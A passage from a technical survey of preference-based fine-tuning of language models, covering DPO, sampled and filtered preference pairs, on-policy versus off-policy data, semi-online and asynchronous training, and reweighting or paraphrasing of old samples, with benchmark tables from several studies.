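They interpret this to mean that the chosen responses are decisive. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only where $\pi_w$ is small can lead to similar policies. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the formula returns $\pi_w$, so they think it is unreasonable to expect a policy much better than its chosen responses.

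That last inference depends on $\beta$, which in practice is often 0.1 or less. If the chosen responses in the four-response example are best-of-4 winners and the rejected ones are separate random draws, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained policy matches best-of-4 and writes D, the best response, 34% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and D's share becomes 99%. A policy trained with a small $\beta$ can therefore differ from the rejected responses in the same direction as the chosen ones, but by much more.

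For their experiments, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a 2024 supervised model from the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and gathered five responses to each, mostly from existing datasets and other models. A reward model ranked the five. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the untrained model scored 12.7%:

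| Rank of the other response | Best response chosen, this one rejected | This one chosen, worst response rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Second best | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Middle | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Second worst | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Worst | 36.5% | – |

Changing the rejected response moved the win rate by three points at most. Changing the chosen response from second worst to best raised it by almost eleven points, from 25.8% to 36.5%. A better chosen response also widens the reward gap between the two responses, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. With identical chosen responses, widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the win rate only from 31.6% to 33.0%. With the gap held near 3.5, better chosen responses raised it from 24.3% to 33.0%.

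In the *Sweet Spot* experiments, by contrast, training was ruined when the rejected response was almost as good as the chosen one. The difference probably comes from how the candidates were generated. The second-best of five responses from several models is visibly different from the best, whereas two of the highest-scoring answers among 400 from one policy may differ in score mainly because of noise in the judge.

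### Learning from contrast alone

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesised that the difference between two responses can improve a policy even when both are worse than the responses it already writes. They illustrated this with a toy experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model whose answers averaged 5.9 bold section headings. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, whereas DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

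Their full-scale test used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues. For each prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on models of up to 72 billion parameters and on GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0.

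The quality range of the chosen responses may explain the conflict, though the starting model cannot. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of chosen responses mattered up to roughly the policy's own level. Chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is much weaker than the policy, gave an average of only 59.3, while those from models stronger than the 3B one added little. Some of the low-ranked chosen responses in the other study may be below the policy's level.

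The benchmarks differ too. Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, which tests chat. On GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, moving from the second-worst to the best chosen response raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.4%. An average over 11 benchmarks, many of them for knowledge, mathematics and code, would hide much of the effect on chat. This can only be part of the explanation, because the weak Qwen pairs also beat the official data on AlpacaEval 2, by 36.1% to 32.8%.

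Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap in ratings between paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Preferring the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse than it was before training. Both responses in these pairs were far better than the policy's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

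Sampling and filtering fits within these limits. A chosen response picked from the policy's own samples is usually at or above the policy's typical level, so the developer mainly needs a clear contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, applies the same idea to reasoning. Its developers took completions that no longer provided a useful training signal by themselves and paired them with even worse completions for DPO.

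Using one fixed pair of models to create the contrast has a cost, however. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that the two models also differ in style. If the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$, then guessing the label from that feature alone is correct with probability

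$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, a guess about which model wrote a response, based only on bullet points, is right 75% of the time. More data does not reduce this figure, so DPO can lower its loss by learning the style instead of the quality. In experiments with OLMo2-1B-SFT, datasets built from single pairs of models lowered the average score by 0.14 points, while the original dataset, which drew on many models and a language-model judge, raised it by 4.80. Adding more models closed part of this gap for most of the policies tested, even without a judge.

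Geng and colleagues found no such penalty on the 7B version of the same model, where data from one pair of Qwen models matched the original data. The two studies used different policy sizes, generating models and benchmarks, so the cause of the discrepancy is uncertain. The shortcut is much weaker when one policy writes both responses. The policy's habits then appear equally in both, so a stylistic feature can predict the label only if the judge favours that feature or something correlated with it.

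### Must the candidates come from the model itself?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared a policy's own responses with the ready-made ones in UltraFeedback. The same judge, a small comparison model called PairRM, labelled both. They trained each model for two rounds of DPO in every possible order. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

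| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (supervised) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Ready-made | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Ready-made, then ready-made | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Ready-made, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own, then ready-made | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which Meta had already trained on preferences, learned more from its own responses than from ready-made ones in every round. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, did best when it trained on ready-made responses first and then on its own. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, never did better with its own responses, although all its changes were small. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which were also weak starting points, showed the same pattern as Phi-2.

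Sun and colleagues explain this by two stages of training. A policy that rarely writes good answers first needs varied examples of what the judge likes, and only later benefits from refining its own best answers. To separate the effects of variety and quality, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the ready-made ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised the win rate by 5.4 points and the ready-made ones by 12.7. After a first round on ready-made data, a second round added 8.6 points with Llama-3 responses, 3.0 with more ready-made data, and 12.5 with Zephyr's own responses. Good responses from another model thus provided much, but not all, of the second-round gain.

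They also propose a quick test for choosing the data. For each prompt, the judge compares two of the policy's responses with two ready-made ones, and the developer uses whichever source wins more often. At the start, the policy's own responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which matches the training results. The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own data. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of comparisons, but ready-made data helped more. In a separate, length-controlled comparison they won only 46%, so the test's outcome depends on how the responses are scored.

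Length accounts for part of the benefit of on-policy data as well. After two rounds of training on its own responses, Llama-3 wrote answers 29% longer than before. Its raw win rate rose by 26 points and its length-controlled win rate by 20, so controlling for length removes about a quarter of the gain. Two rounds of training on ready-made data made its answers 10% shorter.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, ran a direct swap. They applied the *Sweet Spot* recipe in seven European languages, with 64 samples per prompt, the highest-scoring one chosen and the one nearest $\mu - 2\sigma$ rejected. They trained EuroLLM-9B once on its own responses and once on responses from aya-3B, a smaller model. These are the average changes across the seven languages on a set of structured tasks, for training on all languages together:

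| Training | Own responses | Responses from aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring response | 0.0 | −6.8 |
| DPO on pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from using the policy's own responses, not from the quality of those responses. The experiment cannot establish this, because the gains from DPO are tiny with either source and aya-3B is a weaker model that they sampled at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM, which leaves less variety to choose from. The source has a larger effect on imitation. Copying a weaker model's best answers did real damage, while learning from the contrast between its good and bad answers did none, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts.

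In a small test on the Danish tasks, online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, while offline DPO gained about 0.6. The online run drew only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of freshness alone.

Using the policy's own outputs for only some of the rejected responses may be enough when the chosen responses are already good. When Pan and colleagues used them as the rejected responses in 10% of the data, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% gave no further benefit. With poor chosen responses, the same change added only two points. They also proved that if the chosen responses stay fixed and all the rejected ones are sampled from the current policy, DPO with a small $\beta$ comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response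 and lowers that of the rejected one, and a small $\beta$ gives all pairs nearly equal weight. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples, so the rejected responses contribute little to the update. In their experiment, the two methods reached 37.6% and 35.8%. The result does not cover sampling and filtering, where the chosen responses also come from the policy.

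### How many candidates are enough?

Sampling more candidates improves the best one, but with diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 averages $1.2\sigma$ above the mean, the best of 16 averages $1.8\sigma$ and the best of 200 averages $2.7\sigma$. Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct follow the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues obtained 31.9% with the better and worse of two samples, 45.2% with the best and worst of five, and only 49.1% with the best of 400 paired with a response scoring near $\mu - 2\sigma$.

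Drawing a fixed number of samples also takes the same effort for every prompt. *BEACON* describes a rule for deciding after each sample whether to continue. The rule treats the scores for a prompt as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, starts with three samples, and updates its estimates after each new one. A precomputed table gives the expected improvement in the best score from further sampling. Sampling stops when that improvement is below the minimum the developer has set to justify another sample. The rule therefore stops early when the scores barely vary or when one response already scores far above the rest.

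When the method was used only to select answers to mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.0% accuracy with an average of 6.5 samples, compared with 55.2% for best-of-32. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B needed an average of 15.8 samples to reach 32.8%, compared with 33.4% for best-of-32. The evidence for preference data comes from one preliminary experiment on one benchmark. Over seven rounds of DPO, the method gave about the same accuracy as the fixed 16-sample baseline, and it needed fewer samples as Qwen2.5-7B's answers became more consistent.

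The stopping rule is based only on the best response and doesn't account for the benefit of finding a suitable one to reject. Judging by the *Sweet Spot* results, this should rarely matter, since an ordinary response works nearly as well as a poor one as the rejected response. Drawing samples one at a time is slow, but drawing them in batches of four made the procedure 2.3 times as fast and raised the average number of samples only from 15.8 to 17.2.

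### Which pairs can a developer drop?

Scoring also lets a developer train on fewer prompts. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept only the hardest 10% of pairs in four public datasets. To measure difficulty, they took a separate model already trained with DPO and compared how much that training had raised the probability of the chosen response and of the rejected one. A smaller difference meant a harder pair. In UltraFeedback, each prompt has one pair, so dropping a pair also drops its prompt.

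Tülu-3-8B-SFT trained on the hard tenth of the data matched or beat the same model trained on all of it. Its length-controlled win rate was 20.6% against 18.1% on one dataset, and the two tied at 18.4% on UltraFeedback. A random tenth scored only 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the hard tenth. A tenth of the data was therefore enough mainly because the datasets were redundant, and careful selection added a little more.

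*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) favours the opposite kind of pair. In its experiments on reasoning, the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as all 16,500. It compares the quality of two written arguments, whereas Qi and colleagues measure how strongly a trained model already separates them. A pair would rank highly under both rules if it had a wide gap in quality that the model had not yet learned to recognise. A small or negative gap in the model's own preferences can also mean that the label is wrong, so the selection by Qi and colleagues is safest where the judge is reliable.

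## How fresh do the samples have to be?

Every training step changes the policy, so samples drawn before training resemble its current output less and less. A developer can get fresh samples by copying the latest weights into the model that generates responses. Let $s$ be the number of training steps between copies. Online training copies the weights after every step ($s = 1$), and offline training copies them only at the start ($s = \infty$). In the published experiments, copying the weights occasionally gives most of the benefit of online training, but how often they must be copied depends on the loss, the learning rate and the task.

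### Iterative DPO and online AI feedback

Iterative DPO renews the samples by running the offline procedure in rounds:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A judge scores or ranks them.
3. The developer pairs a better response with a worse one.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with the DPO loss.
5. The new policy writes the next set of responses.

A round usually covers the whole set of prompts, so thousands of steps can pass between renewals of the samples. The judge often stays the same, so its errors carry over from round to round.

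Renewing the samples changes which comparisons the policy learns from. In the four-response example, C and D are the two best responses, but a best-versus-worst pair from four draws of the reference policy compares them only 0.6% of the time. If the first round brought the policy to the target policy for $\beta = 1$, a pair chosen the same way from four draws of the updated policy would compare them 26% of the time.

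Shrinking each round to a single batch gives fully online DPO. Guo and colleagues called their version online AI feedback (OAIF). At each step, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and training updates the policy once on that pair. The judge scores the responses in both orders and the method averages the scores, because a language model may favour whichever response comes first. The gradient treats the responses and the label as fixed data, so the update has the same form as in offline DPO.

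They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model from 2023, with the much larger PaLM 2-L as judge. The offline versions used the same losses on human comparisons collected in advance. One of the losses, IPO, replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared error that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses. Human raters compared the resulting models:

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
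|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| Helpful conversations, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless conversations, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

Offline DPO also overfitted. Its win rate on summaries dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, while the online version kept improving. The online model wrote longer summaries, but raters scored them higher than the other models' summaries of the same length.

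These comparisons change the judge as well as the samples, and the results depend heavily on the judge. An automatic evaluator preferred online to offline DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L was the judge, 47% with the smaller PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. Fresh samples with a weak judge therefore did worse on this task than old samples with human labels. In another test by Guo and colleagues, online DPO with a frozen reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the version judged by PaLM 2-L.

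It is easy to change what a judge prefers if it follows written instructions. Asking the judge to prefer helpful and very short answers cut the policy's average answer from about 120 tokens to about 40. Raters' quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, still slightly above the starting model's 3.19.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises OAIF for reducing the judge's feedback to a choice between two responses and for reusing losses designed for offline data. Its method trains on scores from the judge, and the paper reports better results than online DPO and similar methods.

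### Between offline and online

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied $s$ directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, on mathematics problems with an automatic checker and on ordinary user requests with a reward model. For mathematics, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and for chat, the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Their offline baseline also uses sampling and filtering, with the starting model writing all the responses, so the experiment tests renewal more directly than a comparison with old human-labelled pairs would.

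The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo (the 1106 version) as grader, and the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as grader:

| Training | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
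| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and 46% on AlpacaEval 2. Updating the generator every ten steps raised the AlpacaEval figure to 97%. The semi-online and online scores on Math500 have standard errors of just over one point, so the small lead of $s = 100$ over $s = 1$ is within the noise.

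On Arena-Hard, $s = 10$ compared less favourably with online DPO, scoring seven points lower. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader instead, the two scored within two points of each other, so the size of the gap depends on the grader.

Even at $s = 100$, the samples are quite fresh. At 64 problems per step, the generator wrote responses to about 6,400 problems between updates, only 2.5% of the training set. A full round of iterative DPO on the same problems would last about 4,000 steps, and Lanchantin and colleagues did not test an interval that long.

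On chat, they found $s = 100$ too unstable to use. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts and 32 per step, so 100 steps meant about three passes over the same prompts. They also kept the same learning rate but used a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and a much smaller epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, and epsilon stops this from turning tiny, noisy gradients into full-sized steps. The researchers reported that a larger epsilon made DPO less likely to diverge, so the failure at $s = 100$ may be partly due to the settings rather than to chat itself.

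Two other features of the design may exaggerate the advantage of generating new samples during training. In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO updated the reference policy along with the generator, while offline DPO kept the original one, which pulled it more strongly towards the starting model. The chat runs all kept the original reference policy, but they went through their 1,000 prompts almost fifty times. Offline DPO has no new responses to learn from on later passes, so a larger set of prompts might narrow the gap.

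Without updates to the reference policy, online DPO was also more likely to collapse into very short answers on mathematics, and its accuracy fell. The starting model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, which probably gave training a misleading signal.

Renewing the samples frequently did not keep the outputs varied. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities and found that it fell steeply on mathematics in every online and semi-online run. It did not fall with offline DPO, but there they measured entropy on the training responses, which the starting model had written. They could therefore have missed a decline in the trained policy's own outputs. Rewarding higher entropy did not reliably keep it stable. Entropy fell less on chat, perhaps because a reward model gives graded scores instead of pass or fail.

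Training online on chat prompts alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, so fresh samples do not preserve skills that the prompts and judge don't cover. Mixing chat and math prompts in each batch raised accuracy to 57.3% and slightly improved the chat scores.

These results all come from one starting model. The close match between $s = 10$ and $s = 1$ is good evidence that DPO does not need perfectly fresh samples, but a model with a different size or training history might tolerate more or less delay.

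### Generating and training at the same time

Tolerating older samples saves time because it lets generation and training overlap. A synchronous loop alternates between the two, so the hardware for one sits idle during the other. Lambert notes that one very long answer can also hold up a whole batch, a common problem for reasoning models. An asynchronous loop trains on the previous batch while generating the next one. If generation takes time $G$ per batch and training takes $T$, the time per step falls from $G + T$ to the larger of $G$ and $T$, which at best halves it.

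Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, measured the time saved by training on samples one step old. They trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot with online DPO, once synchronously and once asynchronously, reserving one processor for generation and seven for training in both runs. The asynchronous run took 38% less time, and both models won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers. On school mathematics, asynchronous training of Rho-1B took 129 minutes instead of 218 and reached 52.6% accuracy, compared with 52.2% for synchronous training.

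They also tested older samples on the Reddit summarisation task, using Pythia models from 2023. Each time the policy generated text, it produced enough for $N$ updates, with $N$ between 1 and 64. A run had 256 updates, so at $N = 64$ the policy generated new text only four times. PPO did about as well at $N = 2$ as at $N = 1$, then got steadily worse. Online DPO was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Fine-tuning on the better of two samples lost much more performance than online DPO as $N$ grew, so the contrast between two responses seems to help more than having an extra sample to choose from.

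Larger policies were more robust to older data. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the $N = 64$ model came close to the best trade-off between quality and KL divergence. Using a larger reward model did not improve robustness.

Sampling and filtering can also use idle time inside an online loop. In the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, the generation processor was idle half the time, so Noukhovitch and colleagues used it to produce four responses per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and worst. This doubled the average reward gap, and training reached the same win rate in half as many steps, making it 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous version. But the policy also moved further from its starting point.

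Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO are more sensitive to old samples. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, explain why the number of steps is an incomplete measure of age. The difference between the current weights and the generator's is the sum of all the updates since the last copy,

$$\theta_{\text{current}} - \theta_{\text{generator}} = \sum_{j} \eta\, u_j,$$

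where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $u_j$ is the direction and relative size of update $j$. Doubling the learning rate can therefore age the samples as much as doubling $s$. In their experiments with Llama-3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/s$. A developer who renews the samples half as often should thus expect to halve the learning rate, which gives back some of the time saved.

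Lowering the learning rate can also just postpone a collapse. Among the runs that failed, the number of steps before failure was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a run at half the rate lasted about twice as long. A period of rising reward therefore does not prove that a run is stable. These tests used GRPO without any correction for old samples, so the figures may not apply to DPO.

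Importance sampling, the usual correction, becomes unreliable when the policies differ too much. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few responses then receive very large weights and dominate the update. The paper tracks this with the effective sample size, whose standard form is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ for weights $w$. If one response in a batch of 100 has weight 100 and the rest have weight 1, the effective sample size is only about four. The paper's method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and adjusts the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from rewards to reduce noise. With these changes, training remained stable on samples up to 128 steps old.

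Other recent methods use losses designed for old samples from the start. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matches or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code while needing fewer samples. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports faster training than online DPO and a GRPO variant on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and accuracy that holds up as the samples get older.

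A developer can also get some overlap between generation and training without using old samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline in which the trainer processes responses while the generator is still producing others, and the training data remains strictly on-policy. It reports substantially higher throughput with comparable results.

### Correcting for old samples

When new samples are unavailable or too expensive, a developer can change how much each old pair counts. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, derived such a method, weighted preference optimisation, from an imaginary sampling procedure. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt. If the old dataset contains that exact pair, its label applies. If not, the procedure discards the pair. Over endless repetitions, each old pair would turn up in proportion to the probability that the current policy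 writes both responses. Weighting the DPO loss by that probability has the same effect without any sampling:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \log \rho_\theta(y_r)]\big)\Big].$$

In the derivation, $w(x,y)$ is simply $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, but the probability of a whole response is tiny and varies enormously between pairs. In practice, the method averages over tokens and compares each token with what the policy would typically write:

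$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v} p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to token $v$ at position $t$. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at position $t$. If ten tokens are equally likely to come next, each has a probability of 0.1 and the denominator is also 0.1, so the weight is 1. Without this adjustment, the policy's own responses would get lower weights whenever many continuations were plausible.

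Averaging makes the correction far milder than the derivation requires. If every token in a 100-token response becomes half as likely, the probability of the response falls by a factor of about $10^{30}$, but the averaged weight falls by only about half. WPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that resemble the policy's current output, but it does not reproduce the distribution of online samples.

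Zhou and colleagues first tested it on UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses came from other models. They then built new pairs from five of the starting model's own samples and one response from GPT-4 Turbo, which also did the judging. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Data and loss | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| Other models' responses, DPO | 20.6% | 28.2% |
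| Other models' responses, WPO | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| New pairs, DPO | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| New pairs, WPO | 42.0% | 45.8% |

Reweighting the old pairs added 3.8 points for Mistral and 5.6 for Llama. Switching to the new pairs with ordinary DPO added 17.3 and 16.0 points, although some of that gain comes from GPT-4 Turbo's responses rather than the policy's own samples. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO does not fully close the gap with on-policy training.

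Weighting cannot make an unlikely response informative. If the policy almost never writes an answer, making it ten times rarer barely changes what users see. WPO gives such answers little weight, but it cannot add the mistakes that the policy makes now and the old dataset lacks. This may explain why weighting pairs only by the rejected response worked about as well as weighting by both, whereas weighting only by the chosen response usually did worse than ordinary DPO.

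Rewriting the old responses addresses the problem more directly. In *Beyond Online Sampling*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had the current policy paraphrase both responses in every pair, keeping the content but using its own style. They assume that style largely determines how likely the policy is to write a response, while content largely determines the response's quality. If so, the old labels still apply, so the method needs no new judgements.

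They compared DPO on the old pairs, on the paraphrased pairs and on pairs built from the policy's own new samples. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for a Mistral model from 2023 and a Llama model from 2024:

| Training data | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Llama-3-8B, mathematics | Mistral-7B, chat | Llama-3-8B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
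| None | 41.3% | 74.4% | 17.1% | 20.9% |
| Old pairs | 48.7% | 73.0% | 27.3% | 30.5% |
| Paraphrased pairs | 51.5% | 79.0% | 28.9% | 31.0% |
| New samples | 50.9% | 79.3% | 24.5% | 34.6% |

The paper calls the last row online, but the policy generated those samples before training began. On mathematics, paraphrasing therefore matched a round of sampling and filtering rather than training with $s = 1$. Paraphrasing probably led on Mistral's chat results because the old chat responses, which came from the stronger Llama model, had better content. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

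In a second round on mathematics, new samples did better by 1.5 points for Mistral and 2.0 for Llama. In a separate two-round chat experiment with Llama, they did better by 4.4 points. A paraphrase can preserve the content of an old answer, but it can't add an approach the policy has learned since.

Paraphrasing also introduces errors. Llama preserved the final answer in 91% of the chosen mathematics solutions and 87% of the rejected ones, while Mistral did so in only 78% and 75%. The method needs two generated responses per pair, compared with almost eight when sampling to find a correct and an incorrect answer. On mathematics, however, the figure of two excludes the sampling that first found the incorrect answers to paraphrase.

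*Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* trains a small additional model to estimate the gap between the old data and the current policy, instead of applying one correction to the whole dataset. It uses these estimates to coordinate the generation of new samples with training.

### What developers do

Developers' published recipes mix fixed and fresh data. Meta's Llama 3 recipe generated and labelled data in batches. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite it as an example of training in rounds, with samples that age between rounds. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3, from late 2024, used Noukhovitch and colleagues' asynchronous method with samples one step old.

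Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 still include filtered data, often alongside online reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 was trained with DPO on pairs prepared in advance, while Gemma 3's reinforcement learning stage included an online method that imitates best-of-N. Tencent fine-tuned its robot-planning model on filtered data between two stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek relied more on online training for its R1 reasoning model, applying GRPO at large scale to problems with checkable answers and to other tasks.

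The samples in these "online" recipes are rarely perfectly fresh. Popular open-source tools run generation and training as separate processes that pass responses and weights back and forth. Lambert observes that recent results with language models therefore tend to fall slightly outside policy-gradient theory, which assumes that the current policy generated every sample. Longer gaps between weight updates would make it easier to spread one training run across several data centres.

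## Why does training on a fixed sample fall short of online training?

DPO and standard RLHF can start from the same human comparisons. RLHF adds a separate reward model and new samples, and it usually produces the better policy, even though people supply no further judgements.

This is puzzling because of the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Suppose that $Y$ depends on $X$, and that someone computes $Z$ from $Y$ without looking at $X$ again. Then

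$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Here $X$ is what people prefer, $Y$ is their recorded comparisons, and $Z$ is the reward model together with every label it produces. Sampling new responses adds randomness to $Z$, but that randomness has nothing to do with people's preferences. The knowledge in the pre-trained model does not explain the difference either, because both routes start from it.

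Most reinforcement learning avoids this problem. When a program learns chess, the result of the game shows whether a new move led to a win, whereas in RLHF the policy's only feedback is the reward model's estimate. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore classifies RLHF with a frozen reward model as a form of offline reinforcement learning, since it trains the policy against a model fitted to old data.

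*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy can through the DPO formula. Let $\hat r$ be the reward function that fits the comparisons best. The target policy for $\hat r$ predicts the same preferences as $\hat r$, so it fits the comparisons equally well. No other policy can fit them better, because it would correspond to a reward function that fits better than $\hat r$. The target policy is therefore the solution to both RLHF and DPO, whichever responses the comparisons cover.

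The proof assumes that optimisation is perfect and that the policy can represent the best unrestricted solution. The gap must therefore come from how real networks learn, either because optimisation is imperfect or because reward models and policies learn different functions easily.

Published comparisons of offline and online training don't all measure the same gap. Some compare DPO on old human preference pairs with online training, which has both a separate judge and fresh samples. Others, such as the semi-online experiments, use the same judge for both and change only how often the model generates new samples. Sampling and filtering already has a separate judge, so only the gap due to fresh samples applies to it.

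### The same loss on different samples

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested several explanations in one controlled setting at Google DeepMind. They trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human comparisons and treated its preferences as the truth. They used this "golden" judge to relabel four public datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, conversations about helpfulness, conversations about harmlessness, and votes from a website where users compare chatbots.

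The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter T5 policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a judge of the same size, which then labelled two new responses from the current policy at each step. Both used IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss. The golden judge evaluated each trained policy by comparing its responses with those of a strong fixed policy.

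A policy that moves further from its starting point has more opportunity to improve, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from that point. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The lead was largest on summaries and helpfulness. They tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths for offline training but only one setting for online training, which if anything favoured offline training.

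Training on a fixed sample may fall short because the sample is less varied than the data from an online run, which includes responses from thousands of successive policies. Tang and colleagues saved all of the roughly 128,000 pairs from an online run. Training the starting model on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the same weights and data produce the same updates. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again. With IPO, the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the original offline pairs on three of the four datasets, but came much closer to online training on the chatbot votes.

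The order of the pairs therefore matters, apparently because a pair is most useful for training a policy similar to the one that generated it. But a small amount of shuffling did no harm, which agrees with the semi-online results.

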